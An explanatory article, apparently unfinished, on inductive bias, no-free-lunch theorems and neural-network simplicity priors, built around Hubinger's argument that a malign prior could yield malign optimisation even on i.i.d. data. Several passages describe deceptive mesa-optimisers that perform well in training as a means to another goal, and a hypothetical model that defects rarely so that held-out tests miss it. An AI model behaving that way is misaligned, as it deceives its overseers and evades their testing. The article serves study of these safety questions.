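# Inductive bias and malign optimisation in systems trained on i.i.d. data

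## What do inductive bias, i.i.d. data and malign optimisation mean?

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning algorithm choose one function over others that fit its training data equally well. Many functions fit any finite set of examples, so what the learner does on a new input depends partly on the examples and partly on its bias. Usually the bias matters for accuracy, because a learner with a suitable bias needs fewer examples. AI safety researchers also worry that a bias might favour a model that predicts well only as a means to some other goal, and that will predict badly once bad predictions serve that goal better. In July 2020 Evan Hubinger, one of these researchers, argued that this could happen even if the data used in training and the data the model later receives come from the same source.

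He argues against the common assumption that a model is reasonably safe as long as it only receives inputs of the kind it was trained on. His argument uses a few terms from statistics, and a small example helps explain nearly all of them.

### A spring, a line and a curve

Suppose an engineer wants to predict how long a spring will be when a load hangs from it. She picks loads at random between 1 and 5 kilograms, every load equally likely, and measures the spring each time. For easy arithmetic, let her first four loads be 1, 2, 4 and 5 kilograms, and the lengths 12, 14, 18 and 20 centimetres. A straight line fits all four exactly: with x for the load, the length is 10 + 2x. So does a wiggly curve,

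10 + 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 5),

because the added product is zero at each of the four loads. Between the measurements the two disagree. At 3 kilograms the line gives 16 centimetres and the curve gives 20.

The engineer's loads are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), which means that no draw affects any other and all of them come from one fixed distribution. The loads would not be independent if she chose each one after looking at the last result, and the distribution would change if she switched to heavier loads halfway through.

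She fits her function to the *training data*, here the four measurements. If she is careful, she also sets aside some measurements as *held-out data* (also called validation or test data) and uses them only to estimate how well the finished function does. *Deployment data* are the inputs that arrive once people use the predictor. In the i.i.d. setting, all three come from the same distribution.

The set of functions a learner can choose from is its *hypothesis class*, and the *loss* is a number that measures how badly a function does, such as its average squared error. The line and the curve both have zero loss on the training data. If the line is correct, the curve's average squared error over all loads from 1 to 5 kilograms is about 5.3 square centimetres, a typical error of a little over 2 centimetres, but the learner cannot detect this from the four measurements.

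Most people would choose the line. Something other than the data leads to that choice, and it is called an inductive bias. It can enter in several ways. The hypothesis class might contain only straight lines. If it also contains curves, the engineer might add a penalty for complicated formulas to the loss, or her fitting procedure might happen to reach simple formulas first.

A Bayesian learner makes its bias explicit. Before any data arrive it gives every hypothesis h a weight P(h), the *prior*. After seeing data D it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to those data, and rescales so that the weights sum to one. The result is the *posterior*:

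P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) P(h′), where the sum runs over all hypotheses h′.

Suppose the learner starts with a weight of 0.9 on the line and 0.1 on the curve. Both predict the four lengths perfectly, so the posterior weights are still 0.9 and 0.1, and the forecast at 3 kilograms depends on the starting weights. A fifth measurement of 16 centimetres at 3 kilograms would reduce the curve's weight to zero, but a richer hypothesis class would still contain many other curves that pass through all five points.

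For a Bayesian learner, the prior's influence on the posterior becomes negligible as data accumulate, at least among hypotheses that had some prior weight. Hubinger granted this in an earlier post, *Inductive biases stick around*, but expected inductive bias to keep mattering in modern machine learning as datasets and models grow.

A neural network, though, has no table of prior weights. It is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and is usually trained by *gradient descent*, an algorithm that repeatedly calculates how the loss would change with each parameter and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it. Rohin Shah, summarising Christiano's work for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, wrote that one can think of any learner's inductive bias as its "prior". Some dispute how far this analogy holds. The forum post *some afaik-open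 problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff* argues that Bayesian updating of a network's initial distribution on the data is typically a completely different learning algorithm from gradient descent, which searches only locally. Theorists are still trying to replace the analogy or make it exact. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, presented one such programme, which tries to predict how a network will generalise by relating its training data to the structures that form inside it.

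### Error, shift and pursuit of a goal

Once the spring predictor is in use, it might output 20 centimetres for a 3-kilogram load when the correct answer is 16. The loss measures only the size of the error, 4 centimetres, but its cause matters a great deal for safety.

The most mundane possibility is that the learner selected the curve by ordinary error, and the curve is wrong at 3 kilograms. No part of the predictor is optimising for the wrong answer, and a few more measurements in that region would probably correct it.

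A predictor can also fail because its inputs have changed. Suppose the learner has found the line, which is correct from 1 to 5 kilograms, and a user hangs 50 kilograms on the spring. The line predicts 110 centimetres, but a real spring of this sort would bend out of shape under a much smaller weight. This is failure under *distribution shift*, a difference between the distribution of inputs in training and in use.

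A system can also produce an error in pursuit of a goal. In this case, the predictor would contain an accurate model of the spring, compute 16 centimetres, and output 20 because the false figure leads to an outcome it ranks higher. No spring predictor does this, because it has no model of what people do with its answers and no ranking of outcomes. The worry is about much more capable learners on much broader tasks, and it assumes that training can produce a system with an objective.

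*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out that idea. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A *learned optimiser*, which the paper calls a *mesa-optimiser*, is a trained model that does this. Gradient descent is also an optimiser, and it searches over parameters. When it produces a model that runs its own search, there are two optimisers with two objectives, and the programmers wrote only the objective that gradient descent uses.

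The prefix "mesa" was proposed as the opposite of "meta". Meta-optimisation sits one level above the ordinary training process, and mesa-optimisation sits one level below, as Hubinger explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). In the same interview he called optimisation "notoriously difficult to define".

Whether a system is an optimiser under the 2019 definition depends on what happens inside it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no search; its designer did the searching. An image classifier with a low error rate generally runs no search either. Good performance on a task therefore does not show that a model is an optimiser or, if it is, what its objective is.

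They illustrate the second problem with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. Training rewards the agent for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things therefore earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the second agent may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. Both objectives fit the training rewards, just as the line and the curve both fit the same data. The failure combines distribution shift with the pursuit of a goal, because the change in the mazes exposes a wrong objective that the agent already had but never concealed.

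A *deceptive model* is a learned optimiser that has modelled its training objective well enough to score highly on it, and does so as a means to a different objective. It behaves well in training because that serves its own objective, and it would behave otherwise if it calculated that doing so would serve that objective better. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues counted this among the most dangerous forms the problem could take, but stressed that nobody knew whether future systems would produce it.

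*Malign optimisation* means harmful behaviour that results from a learned system's pursuit of a goal, as opposed to ordinary error.

### Hubinger's claim

The 2020 argument began as a reply to Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. His post *Learning the prior* (paulfchristiano, 2020) considers a learner that must answer new questions, given a set of old ones with known answers. The usual method is to fit a network to the old set and run it on the new one. Christiano objected that this relies on a "somewhat strange prior", which depends on the details of training. The result might be the network with the smallest parameters, the one that gradient descent finds most easily, or the one that works best under dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. He saw no reason for any of these to resemble the beliefs of a sensible person who had studied the old answers,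 and he considered the mismatch a safety problem.

In the simplest version of his remedy, people study the old cases and then forecast answers to a random sample of the new questions. A network trains on those forecasts and answers the remaining questions. People carry the lessons from the old distribution to the new one, and the network only works on i.i.d. draws from the new questions. A reader, ESRogs, asked whether the strange prior came back at the second step, since the network still has to generalise from the sampled forecasts to the others. Christiano replied that one can draw as many i.i.d. samples as one likes, and that neural nets "are fine in that regime". ESRogs took this to mean that a strange prior matters only when a model meets a different distribution from the one it trained on.

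That is the usual view, and Hubinger accepts much of it in his post *Learning the prior and generalization*. He wrote that with i.i.d. data, enough training will eventually produce the desired behaviour, and that even before then, the rate of catastrophic behaviour on held-out data lets one bound its probability in use. There is no such assurance for inputs from outside the training distribution. Zero training error is compatible with any behaviour on those inputs, just as the engineer's four measurements are compatible with any answer at 50 kilograms, so inductive bias determines how the system behaves there.

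But he thought some of the difficulty also arises on-distribution. Take a model whose only job is to learn a distribution, as a language model learns the distribution of text. No test can establish that a new data point came from the same distribution as a given dataset, because for any dataset, new point and probability, there is a distribution that could have generated the dataset and that gives the point that probability. If a model nonetheless assigns high probability to fresh i.i.d. points, its implicit prior must already have favoured the true distribution over its rivals. In the spring example, a load of 3 kilograms is well inside the range from which the engineer draws, but the line and the curve still give different answers there. A learner that correctly answers 16 after four measurements does so because of its inductive bias.

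Hubinger told Shah in the comments on the post that he cared because, if performance on i.i.d. data comes from the prior, a malign prior could lead to malign optimisation on i.i.d. data too. A *malign hypothesis* here is one that predicts well as a means to some other goal and will predict wrongly when that serves the goal. A *malign prior* gives such hypotheses enough weight, relative to the true one, to control important predictions. Under Christiano's post, a commenter called Ofer raised the related possibility that a network trained on i.i.d. examples might, in the limit, run into the problems of the universal prior (a prior over all computable hypotheses), and might do so during training.

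Hubinger also doubted that real systems ever get truly i.i.d. data, because training happens before deployment and a model might detect the difference, for example from news that someone has factored the large number RSA-2048. This objection is separate from the argument from the prior, which is supposed to hold even for strictly i.i.d. data and depends on three claims.

One claim in Hubinger's post is that every learner needs a prior. He acknowledged that this part of the post restates the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results about what learning can achieve without assumptions. The claim is no cause for alarm by itself, because some priors, such as a preference for straight lines, are harmless.

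It must also be possible for the prior to be malign, which depends on what the particular learner favours. A hypothesis class that includes every possible program will contain malign hypotheses, but their presence alone doesn't make the prior malign. That depends on how much weight they have relative to the true hypothesis. For a Bayesian learner, as with the line and the curve, if a malign hypothesis and the true one give the training data the same probability, training leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. For a network trained by gradient descent, the corresponding question is whether training would tend to produce a malign model at all.

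The remaining claim is that i.i.d. testing would not expose the malign hypothesis. If it did, developers could decline to deploy the model, which was roughly Shah's objection. The claim is easiest to understand when failures are rare. For example, a function might follow the engineer's line everywhere except in a band one gram wide. If a random load has a 1 in 4,000 chance of falling in that band, a held-out set of 1,000 loads would miss it about 78 percent of the time.

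In the comments on *Learning the prior*, Daniel Kokotajlo described a hypothetical model with a goal. The model trains on N answers and then gives 10N more in use, all to questions from the same pool. It cannot tell training from use, but it could give a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. For large N, it has about a 90 percent chance of getting through training without a catastrophe, and then roughly a 63 percent chance of causing at least one in use. Christiano agreed that i.i.d. sampling only bounds average quality, and that failures too rare to appear in training need some other remedy. Hubinger also agreed with Kokotajlo. He wrote that training on real samples from the deployment distribution helps a lot because it makes the limiting behaviour correct, but that with finite data one can still end up with a deceptive model that defects some percentage of the time.

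## Why can no learner do without a prior?

The least disputed part of Hubinger's argument is that every learner needs a prior, and one can check this by counting in a small enough case. Suppose the inputs are the eight three-bit strings, from 000 to 111, and each has a label of 0 or 1. A learner has seen that 000, 001, 010 and 011 are labelled 0 and that 100 is labelled 1. It has to guess the labels of 101, 110 and 111.

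There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label all eight inputs. Only eight of them agree with the five known labels, one for each way of labelling the remaining three inputs. One of the eight is the rule "the label equals the first bit", which most people would adopt. Another gives 1 to the input 100 and 0 to everything else. The table compares a learner that follows the first-bit rule, and so answers 1, 1, 1 on the remaining inputs, with a learner that answers 0, 0, 0.

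| True labels of 101, 110, 111 | Correct answers from 1, 1, 1 | Correct answers from 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |

Each learner averages one and a half correct answers out of three. A learner that answered 1, 0, 1 or tossed a coin would average the same, because on each unseen input four of the eight functions give 1 and four give 0. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use a similar example about bowls of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not. Someone who has tried six of the eight kinds must predict whether the other two are tasty. Four possibilities remain, and every method of prediction gets both bowls right in one, both wrong in another, and exactly one right in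 the other two.

To avoid assuming anything, a Bayesian learner might give each of the 256 functions the same weight. After five labels, eight functions still fit the data, all with equal weights, and the learner's forecast for 101 is 50 percent, the same as before it saw any data. This learner can memorise labels but never generalises from them. To favour the first-bit rule after five labels, it must have given that rule more weight than its rivals at the start.

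### The general theorems

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general result of this kind. He measured *off-training-set error*, the probability of a wrong answer on a new draw, given that the draw is not one of the training inputs. The "target" is the true relation between inputs and labels. It may be partly random, so it gives each input x a probability p(x) that the label is 1. Wolpert averaged over all targets uniformly, treating every value of p(x) between 0 and 1 as equally likely, separately for each input. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's statement of the theorem, for every learner, every distribution of inputs and every sample size that leaves some inputs unseen,

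average over targets of the expected off-training-set error = 1/2.

As in the table, the average treats each input separately, so the training labels carry no information about p(x) at an unseen x. The average value of p(x) there is 1/2, so either answer is wrong half the time.

One absurd-sounding consequence concerns cross-validation, the standard practice of trying several learners on data they have not trained on and keeping the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. Wolpert wrote that, loosely speaking, as many targets favour anti-cross-validation as cross-validation. He also noted that this depends on how the answers are scored. It holds if the loss just counts mistakes, but under squared error some learners do better than others before any data arrive. If the labels are coin flips, for instance, a learner that always answers 1/2 has a squared error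 of 1/4, while answers of 0 or 1 average 1/2. This advantage does not come from learning anything from the data.

The argument does not depend on the uniform average. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's machine learning textbook has a theorem without it, in which the target is fixed and some other learner can learn it perfectly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give this version in terms of expected error: if a learner sees at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs, there is a distribution on which its expected error is at least 1/4, while another learner has no error.

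The proof uses a sample of n examples drawn from 2n equally likely inputs. The sample covers at most n of them, so at least half remain unseen. Averaged over every labelling of the 2n inputs, any learner gets half of the unseen ones wrong, so its average error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so at least one labelling gives the learner an expected error of 1/4 or more. A learner that outputs that labelling whatever the data makes no mistakes on it.

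The theorem usually appears with different numbers, which follow from these. Let q be the probability, over random samples, that the learner's error is at least 1/8. The error is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 otherwise, so the expected error is at most q + (1 − q)/8. Since the expected error is at least 1/4, q ≥ 1/7. So for every learner there is some perfectly learnable distribution on which it has at least a 1 in 7 chance of an error rate of 1/8 or worse. The distribution depends on the learner.

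### Why i.i.d. sampling does not remove the problem

Off-training-set error excludes the inputs whose labels the learner has seen. That may seem unfair in the i.i.d. setting, where a test point can repeat a training point. Suppose there are eight equally likely inputs and the learner has memorised the labels of five. A test point will be one of those five with probability 5/8, so the learner's overall error under the uniform average is 3/8 × 1/2, or about 19 percent, compared with 50 percent off the training set.

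Memorising training examples barely helps when the domain is large and inputs are drawn uniformly. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 bits, so a learner that has memorised a million of them will recognise fewer than one test input in a million, and its error under the uniform average is 49.99995 percent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a general bound on the expected gap between off-training-set error and ordinary i.i.d. error, which is at most n/2ᵐ for n training examples and uniformly distributed inputs of m bits. For a continuous quantity, such as the exact load on the engineer's spring, a repeat has probability zero, so the two errors are equal. The two errors are also close for many distributions that are far from uniform, but not for all. For example, if a few inputs made up most of the draws, a learner could do well by memorising them.

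Photographs and paragraphs of text rarely repeat exactly. I.i.d. sampling ensures that a test photograph comes from the same distribution as the training photographs, but it is still new, and the training labels alone do not determine its label.

Hubinger's argument about language models is the counterpart for learners that predict a distribution. It relies on the fact that, for any probability p, some distribution fits the training data and gives a new point probability p. With n different training sentences and one new sentence, for example, the distribution can give the new sentence probability p and each training sentence probability (1 − p)/n.

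The training data do provide evidence against large values of p, the probability of the new sentence. If p were 1, the data would be impossible. More generally, the probability of drawing exactly these n training sentences is (1 − p)ⁿ times what it would be if p were 0. For 1,000 sentences and p = 1/2, that factor is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so any sensible learner would reject the hypothesis. But the factor is about 0.37 for p = 1/1,000 and 0.999 for p = 1/1,000,000, so the data hardly distinguish between these two hypotheses, even though their probabilities for the new sentence differ a thousandfold. Such small values of p are the ones that matter for language, because nearly every particular sentence is rare.

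Moreover, the best fit is p = 0, which gives the training sentences the highest probability any distribution can give them and gives every other sentence zero probability. If fit to the data were the only criterion, the ideal language model would be a list of its training sentences. A model that assigns reasonable probabilities to new text must tend to spread probability over unseen sentences of the right sort, and this tendency is what Hubinger meant by its implicit prior.

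### What does not follow

In the comments on Hubinger's post, Rohin Shah objected that the no-free-lunch theorems don't matter empirically. People do sometimes draw much stronger conclusions from the theorems than they support, and the most tempting mistake is to conclude that all learning algorithms are equally good.

That conclusion depends on the uniform average, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an earlier paper by Rao and colleagues, who described the uniform average as the definition of a random universe in which no number of examples helps predict the next one. All learners do equally badly in such a universe. Wolpert answered that anyone who uses a particular algorithm has to show that the real distribution of problems favours it, and cannot do so by pure reasoning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has not justified the uniform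 distribution either, and that it is unclear what it would mean for the universe to draw learning problems from any distribution. They seem to have the stronger argument. The textbook theorem still holds, however, because its conclusion does not average over targets. For every procedure that turns data alone into predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other procedure does well.

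Sterkenburg and Grünwald go on to argue that many standard algorithms are not procedures of this kind, because they take two inputs: the data and a *model*, which here means a hypothesis class or a prior that the user supplies. Their main example is *empirical risk minimisation*, which picks from a given class the function with the fewest mistakes on the training data. If the class F is finite and the n examples are i.i.d., then whatever the true distribution,

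expected error ≤ error of the best function in F + √(ln |F| / 2n),

where |F| is the number of functions in the class. With a million functions and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.026, so on average the chosen function is at most 2.6 percentage points worse than the best one available. The opposite procedure, which picks the function with the most training mistakes, ends up within the same margin of the worst one. So there is a clear sense in which minimising mistakes is better justified than maximising them.

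This does not contradict Wolpert's theorem. If the domain is large and there are enough examples for the size of the class, the best and worst functions in F are both wrong about half the time under his uniform average, so a learner that comes close to the best does about as well as one that guesses at random.

The bound also shows why we have to choose a class. If F contains every function from 40-bit strings to labels and the learner has a million examples, the last term exceeds 600, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. To get a useful guarantee, someone has to leave functions out or weight them unequally, and the guarantee is only as good as the best function that remains. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly holds that one can justify an algorithm relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification.

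There is still some disagreement about what sort of assumption a learner needs. Wolpert concluded in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that anyone who fits a function to training data and uses it on new cases, for example by training a neural network, implicitly assumes something about the physical universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer a local view, which they take from philosophers who have written on David Hume's problem of induction. On this view, every inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all inferences share one, such as "nature is uniform". The engineer assumes something about springs, and a doctor something about patients. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that each local assumption needs its own justification, and that this eventually leads back to Hume's problem.

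Their account fits neural networks less well, as they acknowledge. A large network can represent practically any continuous function, so one can infer little from the choice of network about which functions the user expects. Many settings of its parameters usually fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent tends to reach particular ones, often those that stay accurate when the parameters are rounded coarsely. The bias therefore comes from the network and the training algorithm together. This matters a good deal for Hubinger's argument, because nobody who trains a network writes down its prior and checks whether it is reasonable.

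### One bias for many tasks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that not every problem needs a learner with a specially designed bias. Their main tool is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. At most one string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string, and this limit halves with each further bit.

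The labels of a dataset are therefore almost certainly incompressible under the uniform average. Goldblum and colleagues derive their own no-free-lunch theorem from this. If the labels are random, a classifier can beat guessing only to the extent that its description contains information about them. For example, a classifier that takes 1,000 bits to describe can save at most about 1,000 bits in encoding a million random yes-or-no labels, because random labels contain no pattern that would allow a larger saving.

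Real labels do have patterns. The researchers trained networks on tables of data and on two standard collections of small images, compressed the networks, and counted the bits needed to store each network and the corrections to its predictions. For most of the tables and both image collections, this took far fewer bits than storing the labels directly, which all but rules out the hypothesis that the labels were uniformly random.

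Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether one bias could serve for very different data. Convolutional networks are designed for images, and they assume that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. The researchers gave such networks tables of data on subjects like airline delays and web page clicks, with each column turned into a pixel. The networks predicted well, even though neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated. A bound on their error based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed came close to the measured error, which suggests that a general preference for simple functions explained most of their success. Language models had a similar preference. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and even an untrained GPT-2 favoured repetitive strings.

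In another experiment, close to the engineer's problem, Goldblum and colleagues fitted high-degree polynomials with a penalty on each term that grew with the square of its degree. When data were scarce, this learner did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial, and when data were plentiful it matched a high-degree polynomial without the penalty. The engineer could likewise keep the wiggly curve in her hypothesis class, provided that she penalises it heavily enough for the line to be preferred until there is enough evidence for the curve.

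The researchers conclude from this that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of how to build models. This is a convincing reply to people who demand a new learner for every task. But the researchers' learners succeed because they have a bias that suits the datasets people collect, and the engineer's penalty is effectively a prior. We are inferring from past datasets that the next one will be compressible too.

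### Solomonoff's attempt at a universal prior

If simplicity works so widely, one might try to build a prior from simplicity alone and include every hypothesis that a computer could represent. Ray Solomonoff proposed this in 1964. His *Solomonoff prior* uses a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program, reading bits from one tape and writing bits to another without ever erasing them. For a string y, the prior is

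M(y) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over the shortest programs p of their kind: those that make U print something beginning with y, and that would no longer do so with their last bits removed. If there were only two such programs, of 3 and 5 bits, M(y) would be 1/8 + 1/32. One can think of M(y) as the chance that U prints y first when its program comes from coin tosses. To forecast the next bit after y, one divides M(y followed by 1) by M(y). Strictly, M falls a little short of a true probability distribution, because some programs stop printing.

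*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines the claim that Solomonoff's prior makes no restrictive assumptions. The argument for the claim is that the prior is a mixture that gives positive weight to every process a computer could simulate. If any such process generates the data, the forecasts eventually approach the true probabilities with probability 1, and their total error along the way is bounded. But this guarantee assumes that the data come from a computable process. That assumption is extremely broad, and Sterkenburg considers it hard to evaluate because nobody knows whether nature is computable in the required sense.

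A more serious difficulty is that no computer can calculate the prior, and an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows why no computable substitute would be universal. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence by computing the predictor's forecast at every step and choosing as the next bit one to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor never does better than guessing on this sequence. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can follow the same procedure and so predict every bit perfectly. This is another no-free-lunch theorem, but it applies to sequences and does not rely on a uniform average.

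The prior also depends on the machine. After ten zeros in a row, most people expect another zero, and in an ordinary programming language "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten 0s and then 1s forever". But a universal machine can have a very short command for the second pattern and none for the first, and its Solomonoff prior would then favour a 1. Defenders of the prior reply that any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so program lengths differ by at most a constant. But that constant has no upper limit across machines, and each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a difference of 100 bits changes the weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

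The defenders' better reply to the worry about the choice of machine is that the forecasts from different machines converge as data accumulate. Sterkenburg cites a dilemma that Neth raised in 2023, which is that this reply conflicts with the use of computable approximations to answer the worry that nobody can compute the prior. By Putnam's argument, each approximation has sequences that it can never learn, and these sequences may differ between two approximations, so their forecasts need not converge.

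The instruction "approximate Solomonoff" also hardly narrows the choice of predictor. Sterkenburg points out that for any computable predictor, some universal machine makes it count as an approximation. He also doubts that simplicity explains the prior's long-run success, which follows from its giving every computable hypothesis some positive weight. How it divides that weight matters in the short run, and that depends on the machine. He advises studying the particular bias of each learner, including neural networks, and asking what data it suits.

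### Necessary, but not therefore malign

Hubinger's claim that a learner needs a prior even on i.i.d. data is therefore correct, but the theorems have no bearing on whether that prior is malign, because they concern only whether answers are right or wrong. In the table above, a function is just three labels, whether a lookup table, a simple rule or a scheming predictor computes them. The theorems do not distinguish between programs that give the same answers, so they cannot show which of them a learner would favour.

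A learner whose prior is badly wrong for its task, like the one that weights all 256 functions equally, does no better than chance on new inputs, and a held-out test would reveal this almost at once. Hubinger fears a different kind of failure, because a malign prior would have to suit the world well enough for the learner to pass such tests.

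## Which functions do neural networks prefer?

Nobody writes down a neural network's prior, so researchers have had to find out by experiment which functions it prefers. A network prefers one function to another if both fit the data equally well but training produces the first more often.

### Networks that can memorise anything

Statisticians used to explain generalisation by limited *capacity*, which is roughly how flexibly a hypothesis class can fit any labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) summarises the central result of this theory. With enough examples, training error is a reliable guide to error on new data for every function in the class, whatever the distribution, if and only if the class has finite capacity. Training error is a better guide when the capacity is smaller.

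Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that limited capacity cannot explain why neural networks generalise. They gave a random category to every training photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. Then they trained several standard networks on these labels without changing any settings. The table gives their results without the usual precautions against overfitting.

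| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

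The same network, trained in the same way, memorises the labels when they are random and learns something general when they are real. A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class must cover both cases, so it has to allow for the 90 percent error that guessing gives. Precautions against overfitting don't explain much of the network's success on real labels either. Random cropping of the photographs and a penalty on large parameters together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 percent.

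Size is not the explanation either. The network with three hidden layers has more parameters than Inception and memorises just as well, but it classifies barely half of the real test photographs correctly. A large network can also generalise better than a small one that fits the same data. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) describes a search in which the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the simplest network able to fit the data.

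### Random parameters as a prior

A network can have a prior without anyone choosing it, because many settings of its parameters compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. A single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, illustrates this. Each input is 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently and uniformly between −1 and 1.

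There are sixteen ways to assign 0 or 1 to the four possible inputs. Based on their volumes, "always 0" and "always 1" have probability 13/48 each, compared with 3/48 if all sixteen functions were equally likely. "Both inputs are 1" and its opposite have probability 1/48 each, and ten other functions have 2/48 each. "Exactly one input is 1" and its opposite have probability zero, because no setting of a single unit computes them.

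A crude way to train the unit is to draw parameters at random until they fit the data. If the data label the inputs 00, 01 and 10 as 0, only "always 0" and "both inputs are 1" fit. The first is 13 times as likely, so the trained unit will output 0 on the unseen input 11 with probability 13/14. This procedure follows Bayes' rule, with a prior that comes entirely from how parameters map to functions.

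Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, named the *parameter-function map*, which takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network then computes. P(f) is the probability that a random setting of the parameters produces the function f. They measured P(f) for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and this network can compute almost all of them.

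Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion random settings of a neural network's parameters and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. According to this formula, the most common function takes up over 1 percent of parameter space, whereas each function would take up about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ of it if all had equal shares. They extrapolate that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can cover at most ten of those.

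All the common functions were simple, in the sense that their lists of 128 outputs contain few distinct patterns and compress well. There is a partial theoretical explanation. For input-output maps that are themselves simple and meet a few other conditions,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The bound does not prove that a given map is biased, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge. It implies that if some outputs are much more common than others, the common ones must be simple.

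### From random draws to gradient descent

People usually train real networks with *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), a version of gradient descent that uses a small random batch of examples at each step, because drawing random parameters until they fit would take far too long. The measured prior is useful only if SGD finds roughly the same functions as random draws would.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two. Their main test used images of handwritten digits labelled "even" or "odd". They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images, a million times from different random starting points, and stopped each run as soon as the network labelled every training image correctly. Then they recorded the network's labels for 100 test images. They counted two runs as finding the same function if their labels agreed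 on all 100 images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

Mingard and colleagues used an approximation to estimate what random draws would produce. As the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, the distribution of its outputs approaches a joint Gaussian, called a *Gaussian process*, and one can calculate how the training labels change that distribution. They drew a million functions from the updated distribution.

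The same few tens of functions, out of 10³⁰, made up 90 percent of the total under both methods. Each one's frequencies under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that turned up under both methods accounted for 97.7 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the Bayesian draws. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the Gaussian process. Other architectures, other versions of SGD, and data on clothing, film reviews and radar signals gave broadly similar results.

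Mingard and colleagues concluded that, to a first approximation, SGD samples functions in proportion to their Bayesian posterior probability. They also found that the optimiser, batch size and learning rate have smaller effects, which they called second-order differences. These can matter a good deal to engineers trying to gain a last percentage point of accuracy.

The agreement is impressive, but it concerns common functions. A million runs cannot measure probabilities much below one in a million, and 100 test images rarely separate functions that differ only on rare inputs. A function that departs from the engineer's line on one load in 4,000 would nearly always count as the same function as the line. The Gaussian process is also an approximation. Mingard and colleagues mention that Wenzel and others, who approximated finite-width Bayesian networks by a different method, found that their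 performance differed more from that of SGD.

### How strong must the bias be?

A correlation between the prior and the trained networks does not show that the prior makes them generalise, because some other property of the networks might do so. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, therefore varied the strength of the bias through the *activation function*, which each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. The common ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The older tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. In a tanh network, the bias towards simple functions weakens as the random starting weights get larger.

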